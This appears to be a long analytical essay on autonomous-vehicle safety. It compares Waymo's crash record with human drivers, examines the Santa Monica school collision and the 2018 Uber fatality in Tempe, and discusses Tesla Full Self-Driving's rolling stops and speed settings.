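Deaths are too rare to show reliably whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 fatal crash involvements among human drivers, or one every 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, when human drivers would typically have had one. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have six at that rate. Waymo counts fatal crashes in its serious-injury category, so it had at most three, leaving aside any unknown cases. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer about one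 time in seven. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to make a claim about deaths. It adds that its cars are designed to avoid speeding, drunkenness and distraction, which is a reason to expect fewer deaths but doesn't show that there have been fewer.

Even the IIHS study relies on Waymo's own crash descriptions and mileage figures. Misdescribing crashes carries some legal risk, because NHTSA can investigate a company whose reports look inconsistent. Waymo also publishes the report number of every crash it counts, so outsiders can check how it classified each one. Mileage is harder to verify, but at the human crash rate, 64 crashes would take only about 16 million miles. Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage threefold for that to explain the whole gap.

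Waymo's results don't carry over to other companies. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 police-reportable crashes, but Cruise didn't publish its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues thought Cruise's cars were slightly more likely than Waymo's to have contributed to their crashes (22% against 16%). A company with a poor record has less reason to release its mileage, so Waymo may be a better-than-average AV company. IIHS wants regulators to require all AV companies to report their mileage.

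Some fleet-wide errors barely affect crash rates. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a federal query into 2,895 of the company's vehicles.

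### Who hit whom

All these figures count crashes regardless of fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews Waymo's federal reports from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 and classifies the 78 driverless crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, including 24 at stop signs or red lights. In 12, somebody hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12, somebody ran into a moving Waymo. Two crashes didn't touch the Waymo, and four were mixed or unclear.

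The descriptions come from Waymo, so they warrant some scepticism, but they fit the IIHS findings. Teoh and colleagues thought Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 64% fewer two-vehicle crashes than human drivers. In a typical two-car crash one driver is mainly at fault, so an average driver causes about half of the two-car crashes he is in. A car that never caused a crash, but was otherwise average, would have only about 50% fewer. If the comparison is fair, Waymo's cars must also be avoiding some crashes that other drivers' mistakes would have caused.

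Waymo reports that its cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers do, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A car can't do much about an inattentive driver behind it, particularly at a red light. But how it brakes and where it stops also affect the risk, and Understanding AI found that Waymo's own mistakes were nearly always excessive caution.

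In the worst example, in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it, but just over two minutes after it stopped, an SUV swerved to pass it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. In Arizona the following month, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo and the car ran over his foot, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

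Stopping when in doubt is usually safe, but on a freeway it shifts the danger onto the drivers behind, so the record for other road users matters too. The IIHS sample was too small to show a difference for cyclists. Waymo's cars hit or were hit by three, and two or three would be expected at the human rate. Waymo's longer record has 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected under its benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. These figures suggest that Waymo's passengers haven't gained safety at the expense of people outside the car.

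### Which human?

The average human crash rate includes people who should not be driving. Suppose nine drivers in ten have one crash each over some long distance, and the tenth has ten. The average is 1.9. A car that has 1.5 crashes over the same distance is safer than the average, but nine of the ten drivers would be safer driving themselves.

Waymo's cars do much better than that hypothetical car. At 0.32 of the average, they would have 0.6 crashes, fewer than the one crash each careful driver has. But this depends on how bad the tenth driver is. If he has thirty crashes, the average rises to 3.9 and Waymo's figure to 1.25, which is worse than a careful driver's. To know whether Waymo's cars crash less than careful drivers, we would need the distribution of risk among drivers in these cities, which is hard to measure. Police record which drivers in crashes were drunk, but nobody tracks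 how many miles people drive drunk without crashing.

Waymo cites a study led by the insurer Swiss Re, which compared liability claims over 25 million miles. Compared with all human-driven cars, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, a tougher benchmark, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles don't explain Waymo's advantage. This benchmark could still include drivers who were drunk or looking at a phone.

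The choice of benchmark also affects whether people will accept the cars. Most drivers in the AAA Foundation survey rated themselves safer than others, so a car that is only slightly safer than average will seem to them less safe than their own driving, even if many of them are wrong about how safely they drive. That suggests people will want the cars to be safer than average by a larger margin, though how large is unclear. At Waymo's crash rate, even a driver who is twice as safe as average would have about a third fewer crashes.

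Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, complains that people have expected AVs to be flawless while accepting human drivers' record. Waymo similarly cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which deploying AVs that are only slightly better than people prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. This is a good argument about total deaths, but it doesn't give careful drivers a reason to ride in one.

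### A model of a careful driver

No one can separate careful drivers' miles from everyone else's, so Waymo simulates a careful driver. Its older model is NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Scanlon and colleagues (2026) report a test on 16 simulated conflicts in which someone else made the dangerous move. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the crashes (75%), and NIEON prevented 10 (62.5%). The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON.

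Waymo's system did better than an attentive human, but by only two crashes. Waymo (2022) had published the same results four years earlier and cautioned that the aim was to try out a method.

Waymo (2026) has since introduced a successor, the Reference Driver or ReD, which it developed with Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) and published in *Nature Communications*. The older model mainly estimates *when* a person would react. ReD also simulates what she would do. It rests on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats behaviour as an attempt to minimise surprise. In information theory the surprise of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability:

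surprise = −ln p

If a driver thinks a waiting car has a one-in-ten chance of pulling out, her surprise is 2.3 when it does. If she had put the chance at one in a thousand, her surprise would be 6.9. The simulated driver keeps predicting what other road users will do. Surprise builds up as events depart from her predictions, and she keeps revising her beliefs and picking a manoeuvre, such as braking, swerving or both.

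*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), which appears to be the preprint, tests the model on three situations: a car ahead brakes, an oncoming car drifts across, and another car fails to give way at an intersection. The model reproduced a wide range of findings about how people respond. All three involve other vehicles, so the results are weaker evidence about how people react to a child on foot.

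*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that a poor reference driver would let a poor AV pass. Waymo has an obvious interest in a driver it can beat, but it has released ReD's research code under a non-commercial licence, which at least lets academics check it for bias in Waymo's favour.

ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates a hazard and slows down before any conflict arises. Models of last-second reactions don't capture this early slowing, which became the main issue after a collision outside a school.

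### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, turned left and drove up a street where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car, walked to its front and ran across the road from behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her with its front right corner. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents.

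The NTSB hasn't given an impact speed. Waymo put it at under 6 mph in a statement quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, and a copy of its federal crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* lists 6 mph. Waymo also claimed that a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14 mph. It attributed this estimate to a peer-reviewed model, according to Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car has more than five times as much at 14 mph as at 6. If the estimate is right, the software spared the child a much worse injury.

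But the comparison is with a human "in this same situation", who drives past the school at 17 mph exactly as the Waymo did and differs only in reaction time. A careful parent who saw the queue, the crossing guard and the other children might already have been going slower.

A little arithmetic shows how much that could matter. Under steady braking, a car loses the same amount of *speed squared* over a given distance, however fast it was going. From Waymo's figures:

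17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

15² = 225

Since 15² (225) is less than 253, a car that started braking at the same spot from 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her, as would a car going any speed below about 16 mph. This estimate is rough because Waymo's speeds are rounded and real braking isn't perfectly steady. The attentive human driver in Waymo's estimate brakes later. By the same calculation (17² − 14² = 93), that driver would have needed to be going a little under 10 mph to stop in time, or slightly faster, since a slower car covers less ground while its driver reacts.

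The Waymo was driving legally when it hit the girl. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but the car had left a 15 mph zone only about 40 feet earlier. Someone at Waymo had decided, directly or through the choice of training data, how the car should drive on a 25 mph street next to a school at drop-off time.

Federal investigators are asking about that decision. In the notice that opened its investigation, *ODI Resume* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car exercised appropriate caution, given how close it was to the school and how many children were nearby. NHTSA has since asked Waymo how the company identifies school zones and determines their speed limits. The NTSB was still investigating in September 2026 and hadn't determined a probable cause.

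In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, who studies AVs at the University of San Francisco, notes that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit and many people in school zones don't. So the Waymo probably did better that morning than the average driver would have, and it may well have done better than an attentive driver going the same speed. Whether it did better than a careful driver would have depends on how fast that driver would have been going before the girl appeared.

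### Better values or better sensors?

In Santa Monica, the car braked early because it sensed the child quickly, and it was doing 17 mph because of a value choice. Crash totals don't separate the effects of sensing from those of value choices. In the two-vehicle crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, Waymo's cars rear-ended the other vehicle only twice, compared with the 22 times expected at the human rate. Software can achieve that by noticing brake lights sooner or by leaving a longer gap, and the count would be the same in either case.

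About half of PAVE's 72% came from never speeding or breaking traffic laws, but the same share may not apply to Waymo's similar 68%, because the two percentages describe different crashes. PAVE's comes from a national sample of more serious crashes and assumes that every car obeys the law. Many of Waymo's 64 crashes were minor bumps on city streets, and most began with somebody else's mistake.

Waymo could identify the crashes its value choices prevented by replaying the same conflicts in simulation, with its cars driving as fast and following as closely as the people around them. If their sensors and reactions were left unchanged, any additional crashes would be the ones those choices had prevented.

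## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the choice to delay braking

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators obtained the software's record of the crash, so the software's sensing errors and its designers' choices can be examined separately. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It predicted a collision with 1.2 seconds left, but then delayed braking for a full second, as Uber's engineers had designed it to do.

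The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software in an effort to build an AV. It still had a human operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### From detection to impact

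Uber's software predicted an object's path from its type and its previous positions. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane, and it treated anything it couldn't identify ("other") as stationary. Whenever it changed its classification of an object, it ignored the earlier positions, as if the object had only just appeared. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, shows how often that happened to Herzberg:

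| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
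| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision predicted |

The software planned 1.5 seconds before impact to steer around the pedestrian to the right. She was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later, with the car traveling at 43 mph, the plan no longer worked.

The software then began what Uber called action suppression. For one second, or until the operator took over, it would not brake while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn her that this had started. About 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Vasquez, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down for about five seconds before she looked up about a second before impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

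### What failed and what Uber chose

The misclassifications were technical failures. Ignoring the earlier positions was a design mistake, because something that has been moving steadily across a road will probably keep going, whatever it is. But it was hardly a value choice, since it is difficult to see what anyone gained from it.

The delay was a value choice. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, in which the software detects a hazard that isn't there and the car makes a needless, violent manoeuvre. Waiting a second gave Uber smoother test drives and meant fewer sudden stops for the drivers behind. Streetsblog SF (2018) quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who explained that more cautious software makes the ride safer but less comfortable. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars four months earlier, though, so the operator was the only person aboard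 to benefit, while the risk fell mainly on whoever was in front of the car.

Uber also limited how hard the software could brake. The maximum was 7 m/s², about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, and the braking could build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Engineers call this rate of build-up jerk, and limiting it keeps a stop from feeling abrupt. If the car had started braking the moment it predicted the collision, the most speed it could have lost in 1.2 seconds under that limit was roughly

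½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or about 8 mph

So removing the delay alone would still have left the car going about 35 mph, or a little less because it was already slowing for a turn. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and no delay, the car would have slowed by about 16 mph, by the same calculation. The limits made the ride smoother, but again put people ahead of the car at greater risk.

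The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Early coverage, such as Los Angeles Times (2018), reported this alongside Uber's wish to avoid "erratic vehicle behavior", but the NTSB gives a different reason. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Uber switched Volvo's system off instead of making the two compatible, then made them compatible within nine months of the crash.

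Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. The car's factory braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got broadly similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

Uber's software had no provision for people crossing away from crosswalks. It could extrapolate such a pedestrian's path from her speed if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never assigned her the goal of crossing the road. Uber knew that people jaywalked. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely met jaywalkers, and it trained them with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Leaving jaywalkers out presumably let Uber deploy simpler software sooner, and it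 made people on foot depend on the operator.

Herzberg was crossing illegally, at a spot where signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, and she had enough methamphetamine in her blood to impair her judgement. But Arizona law requires drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian on any roadway, and software that plans only for lawful pedestrians doesn't meet that standard.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both jobs to one operator, which let it run more cars. Uber argued that a new tablet had made logging easy enough for one person. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise used two people per car.

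Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and that kind of experience leads people to stop watching. Uber had reason to worry about its operators' attention, because in less than a year it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine. Yet supervisors rarely watched video from the cameras facing the operators. This arrangement put other road users at physical risk and Vasquez at legal risk.

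The one-second delay was also supposed to give the operator time to take over, but it was of little use for that, whether or not she was paying attention. The NTSB calculates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond, so she could have braked before the delay began. An inattentive operator got one second and no warning, which is too little to regain awareness of the road.

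### The case for waiting

A car that brakes hard at every false alarm is dangerous too. Real emergencies are rare, so most alarms may be false even when the software is good. For illustration, suppose a car meets a real emergency every 100,000 miles and its software falsely detects one every 1,000 miles. If the car brakes hard each time, it makes 100 needless stops for every necessary one. If one in 50 needless stops causes a rear-end crash, the car has two such crashes for every real emergency.

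Uber's record is consistent with that worry. Its test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber from behind. But the NTSB doesn't report how many of those followed needless braking, and people also rear-end Waymos stopped at red lights.

The NTSB partly accepted the defence. It thought briefly suppressing a manoeuvre could be reasonable in software still under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected more strongly to another rule: if the software couldn't prevent a crash within its braking limits, it would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

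The risk of false alarms is a weak justification for that rule. By the end of the one-second delay, the software had rechecked the hazard and still predicted a collision, so a false alarm was less likely, and hard braking could still have reduced the injury. In Tempe, the rule made little difference after the delay, because full braking in the last 0.2 seconds would have slowed the car by only about 4 mph. It could have made a large difference in a crash that the software predicted a second earlier.

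Uber had other ways to deal with false alarms. The software could have alerted the operator at the start of the one-second delay, or braked moderately while it checked. Uber could also have tested at lower speeds, where a needless stop or a failure to detect a pedestrian does less harm. Engineers who can't trust their software to brake have good reason not to test it on a 45 mph road at night.

After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it. It also let the software brake hard to make a crash less severe. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that false alarms had not increased. That is encouraging, but by then the cars were driving a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, and Uber had improved the software in other ways, so the result doesn't show that the old software could have done without the delay at 45 mph.

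Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber ran this test itself, on the case its engineers had most reason to get right. If the result holds, better perception would have made emergency braking unnecessary, and the delay mattered only because perception had failed. But Uber's engineers added the delay because they expected such failures, and their choices determined who would be harmed when the software made a mistake.

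### Who was held responsible

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their fading attention. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the shared values, habits and skills an organisation brings to managing risk. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing factors.

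The Uber unit had more than 1,000 staff and a list of core values, but no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, with no experience in safety management. The unit later set up a separate safety department, put two people back in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that another developer has since acquired the unit.

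The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, which was left to prosecutors. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote that her office took the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had a conflict of interest from earlier work with Uber. She found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and recommended that police investigate Vasquez's conduct further, according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019). Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

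Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone could reasonably expect a backup driver to respond instantly. That is a fair question about the last second, but Vasquez had broken a rule she knew, and she had looked at her phone through much of the trip. Her guilt doesn't make Uber's design any better. The company had planned for an operator who would stay alert, and it had evidence that some didn't. (German and British law now address who answers for a driverless car's conduct.)

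### Choosing in advance, and choosing badly

Uber's designers had time to deliberate, which Patrick Lin thinks makes designers more responsible than drivers. The software did what they had chosen, and it recorded no sensor or system failures on the trip. Uber's other Volvos ran the same system, so any of them could have made the same mistake. An attentive human driver who sees a shape in the road usually brakes before working out what it is, even when it is too late to stop. On this point, the designers' considered choice was worse than an ordinary driver's reflex, so it did not meet the first condition of the argument for AVs, that the chosen values are better than the ones drivers act on.

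Most of the choices had a plausible reason when considered separately. The delay was tolerable if the operator was alert. One operator was enough if the software seldom needed her, and Volvo's braking was redundant if Uber's software could do the same job. None of these assumptions was true on the night of the crash. Nobody at Uber worked full-time on the combined risk, so having months to think about the choices didn't help much.

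This was one crash involving an unfinished system. Uber's later changes show an advantage of software, because a company that finds a bad choice can correct it in every car, which is impossible with human drivers. But Uber made the changes after a death, while federal investigators were examining its data. Arizona hadn't required the company to submit a safety plan before testing, and when the NTSB published its findings 20 months after the crash, other developers could still test there without one.

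## Tesla's rolling stops and speed settings

Unlike Uber's engineers, who made a choice that few drivers would have made, Tesla's engineers built in things that many drivers do every day. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) has rolled through stop signs, and owners can set it to exceed the speed limit. FSD shows which values a company encodes when its customers are the people in the car. It can't show how well a car drives alone because, despite its name, it is only level 2 driver assistance.

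### Seven conditions for not stopping

In October 2020 Tesla sent an update to owners who were testing FSD, with a feature it called "rolling stop". The feature let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where traffic from every direction must halt, without halting. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which the company later filed with NHTSA, lists seven conditions:

1. The owner had enabled the feature in the settings.
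2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
6. The car had enough visibility as it approached.
7. Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. The 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) limit is the speed of a slow jog. The rule was probably more careful than the one most people follow when they roll through a stop sign. It was also deliberate, since somebody at Tesla had to decide when breaking the law was acceptable.

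Tesla told NHTSA that it knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature. That counts for something, but the filing doesn't say how many rolling stops the cars made. If something hasn't happened in n attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. Suppose a rolling stop saves two seconds, and the weight w on a collision is 20 million seconds, as in the cyclist example. Rolling is then worthwhile only if it adds less than a one-in-ten-million chance of a crash. To show that from a clean record, Tesla would have needed

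3 × 10,000,000 = 30 million rolling stops

without a crash, or about 560 for each car in the recall. The fleet may have managed that many, but nobody outside Tesla can tell.

The fourth and fifth conditions also depend on what the software detected. A full stop gives the car and its driver time to check again, which helps most when the software has missed somebody. The rolling stop removed that protection whenever the software classified the junction as empty, even if somebody was there.

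### The recall

Tesla met with NHTSA about the feature on January 10 and January 19, 2022, and decided the next day to recall 53,822 cars. Another software update, due from early February, would switch the feature off without a visit to a garage.

Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* tells owners that the company issued the recall "proactively". That description is generous, because Tesla made the decision 15 months after the feature's release and one day after a second meeting with the regulator. Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, states that a safety defect exists. The defect is unusual because the software did what Tesla had designed it to do.

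The problem continued after Tesla switched the feature off. A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test version of FSD, and Fortune (2023) reported that the faults included failing to stop completely and not always following speed limits.

### Speed as a setting

Tesla also let owners influence the car's speed. Teslarati's *Tesla's FSD Beta has a new Speed Limit Cruise Control feature* describes an early version, Speed Limit Offset, which let owners choose how far above the limit the car would travel. Teslas in the US later got speed profiles that in effect set how aggressively the software drives, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*. The profiles have names such as "Sloth" and "Mad Max", the latter shared with a film series about violent car chases. Unlike an offset, these names don't show owners how far over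 the limit the car may go.

European cars don't have these profiles. They have a Speed Offset setting and a function called Contextual Max Speed. In *Article 39*, the safety case it prepared for European regulators, Tesla asks for permission to match the surrounding traffic "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit", which seems to refer to Contextual Max Speed. Woodard (2026) reports in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* that the European Transport Safety Council objects to both functions.

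Governments have disagreed about whether this matters. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, tested FSD for more than a year and a half before approving it in April 2026, and says that using it correctly makes roads safer. Sweden's Transport Administration asked the EU to vote against approval unless Tesla disables the feature that lets the car break speed limits, according to newmobility.news' *La Suède demande à l'UE de rejeter le système FSD de Tesla* (2026). The EU vote could have taken place on October 6, but Woodard described it as still to come on November 10.

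InsideEVs reports that Tesla defends Speed Offset by saying the human is ultimately in control and can take over at any time. That settles who pays the speeding fine, but it doesn't make the setting a good one. Tesla offers drivers a way to exceed the limit, so it can hardly treat the speeding as the driver's own mistake.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most reports described cars that drove through red lights or moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. In six cases, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

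These look like software failures, since no customer wants a car that turns into oncoming traffic. Neither the opening notice nor NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla that December, mentions speeding or the speed profiles, though the notice allows for other kinds of violation. So the investigation isn't a judgment on Mad Max, but it does bear on Tesla's defence, because NHTSA is asking whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene. Some drivers complained that the car gave no sign of what it was about to do.

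The December letter cites 62 complaints. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, presents this as a rise from 58, but 14 of those 58 were reports from other sources, so complaints rose from 44 to 62.

NHTSA gave Tesla until February 23, 2026, to reply. The company had 8,313 records left to check by hand, at about 300 a day. These records came from a keyword search that, according to Tesla, also returned much irrelevant material, though the headline of Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe* (2026) treats them as potential violations. The investigation was still open in March 2026, when Electrek counted it among three federal inquiries into FSD.

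### A road test in Brussels

Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* briefly mentions that recent testing found FSD speeding and illegally passing cyclists. Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, ran the test, driving a new Model 3 for about 400 km around Brussels between July 20 and July 22. It published its report in September 2026.

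Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* gives the fullest account, from a summer test of FSD in Belgium. The car broke the speed limit on 16 of 29 stretches limited to 30 km/h and in 5 of 12 residential zones limited to 20 km/h. The testers also tried six cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to overtake cyclists. The car did not display the correct limit on any of them and attempted several illegal overtakes, some of which the supervising driver had to abort.

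Press reports made the speeding sound slightly worse than it was. The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026) reported that the car averaged 44 km/h in 30 km/h zones. According to Auto.cz, Johanna.be recorded the car's highest speed on each stretch, and 44 km/h is the average of those peaks only where the car broke the limit. Landymore's *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (2026) mentions well into the article that the car was generally courteous to cyclists and often gave way to them.

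The testers had set Speed Offset to zero and switched off Contextual Max Speed, so they had not asked the car to exceed the limit. In many cases the software read a 30 km/h sign and displayed it briefly, then showed the limit as 50, and the car drove accordingly. The displayed limit was wrong on about 90% of the 30 km/h stretches. The University of Queensland (2026) found in a 100-day trial that FSD also had trouble with limits that apply only at certain times, such as those in school zones.

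The Brussels speeding was mostly a failure to carry out the owner's instructions, so it is a different problem from the rolling stop. But it may still reflect a value choice. When software finds two possible speed limits, its designers can have it follow the lower one until it has better information. On a short street, that would delay passengers by a few seconds.

The test used one car on dry roads, and a campaigning group chose the places, so the results don't show how often FSD speeds across Europe. They do show that a driver who relied on the screen would often have been given the wrong speed limit.

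### Should a car speed with the traffic?

A car that keeps to the limit while others don't creates extra encounters. If the traffic behind it is evenly spaced, then

cars catching up per hour = cars per km × (traffic speed − own speed)

If traffic is travelling at 65 km/h with ten cars per kilometre, 150 cars an hour will catch up with a car doing 50 km/h, and each must brake or overtake. If that car also travels at 65 km/h, none will. Matching the traffic also makes a car more predictable. A driver who expects the car in front to roll through an empty junction may run into it when it stops.

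The argument from user choice has some merit, because owners who find the car too slow may switch FSD off. If FSD drives more safely than they do, tolerating some speeding could therefore save lives. In an invented example, a law-abiding version cuts crashes by 40% but owners use it for only a quarter of their miles, while a faster version cuts crashes by 30% and they use it for three-quarters. The first prevents 10% of their crashes and the second prevents 22.5%.

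Tesla says FSD is much safer, and *Article 39* reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with it than in Teslas that people drive themselves with active safety features on. But drivers choose when to use FSD, and Tesla acknowledges that it doesn't adjust for weather, congestion or time of day. Crashes that human supervisors prevented also count in the software's favor. Senator Markey's office (2026), drawing on a Reuters investigation, called the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading in a letter to NHTSA. Even if FSD is safer overall, it might be safer still at the speed limit. The invented example also depends on the assumption that many owners would stop using the software.

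Tesla's evidence doesn't show whether driving slower than the traffic causes crashes. The company examined 708 moments in Europe when FSD exceeded the speed limit it had detected. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was going no faster than the median vehicle around it. This shows that the car kept pace with traffic, but not that keeping pace prevented crashes. The sample may also leave out the worst cases, because a car that mistakes a 30 zone for a 50 zone can drive at 44 without exceeding the limit it detected.

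Waymo's record is more useful for judging whether a car must speed to be safe. Its cars keep to the speed limit among people who often don't, as Riggs observed of school zones, so if slower driving were dangerous, they should be hit from behind more often. Yet Waymo reports 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than human drivers have. Other advantages of its cars could be offsetting a risk from driving slowly, and the comparison leaves out freeways, where differences in speed can be larger. But on city streets, the record gives little support to the idea that safety requires speeding.

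The harm from speeding is easier to calculate. The Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30* justifies the 30 km/h limit partly by shorter braking distances and less severe crashes. Suppose a child steps out just far enough ahead for a car doing 30 to stop in time. If both cars brake equally hard from the same spot, a car doing 44 still hits her at

√(44² − 30²) ≈ 32 km/h

This assumes that neither car needs time to react. If both take one second to react and then brake firmly (7 m/s²), the faster car has barely begun to slow down at the point where the other car stops, and it hits her at about 42 km/h.

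The child had no say in the owner's choice of profile. Sparrow and Howard's point that people may risk their own lives more freely than other people's applies here, and supporters of user choice can answer it only with the hope that total crashes will fall.

One driver who speeds with the flow of traffic barely affects it, but software that does the same in millions of cars helps set the traffic's speed. If each car matches the others, none of them slows down first. A large fleet that kept to the speed limit would slow the cars behind it and bring traffic closer to the limit.

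On a fast road with no pedestrians, driving slightly over the speed limit to keep up with traffic may be defensible. The case is much weaker on the streets that Johanna.be tested. The car's peak speeds there were highest when traffic was flowing freely, so the need to keep up with other cars doesn't explain them well.

### Learning from customers

Tesla says that FSD is a neural network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans", and that this makes it incompatible with traditional, rule-based regulation. But Tesla decides which human driving counts as high quality, and if the chosen drivers speed, the network will probably speed too, as Etzioni and Etzioni warned. Tesla also doesn't have to let its cars speed just because the network imitates people. Its request to European regulators concerns a maximum speed that the software adjusts, so its engineers can evidently limit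 the car's speed regardless of what the network has learned.

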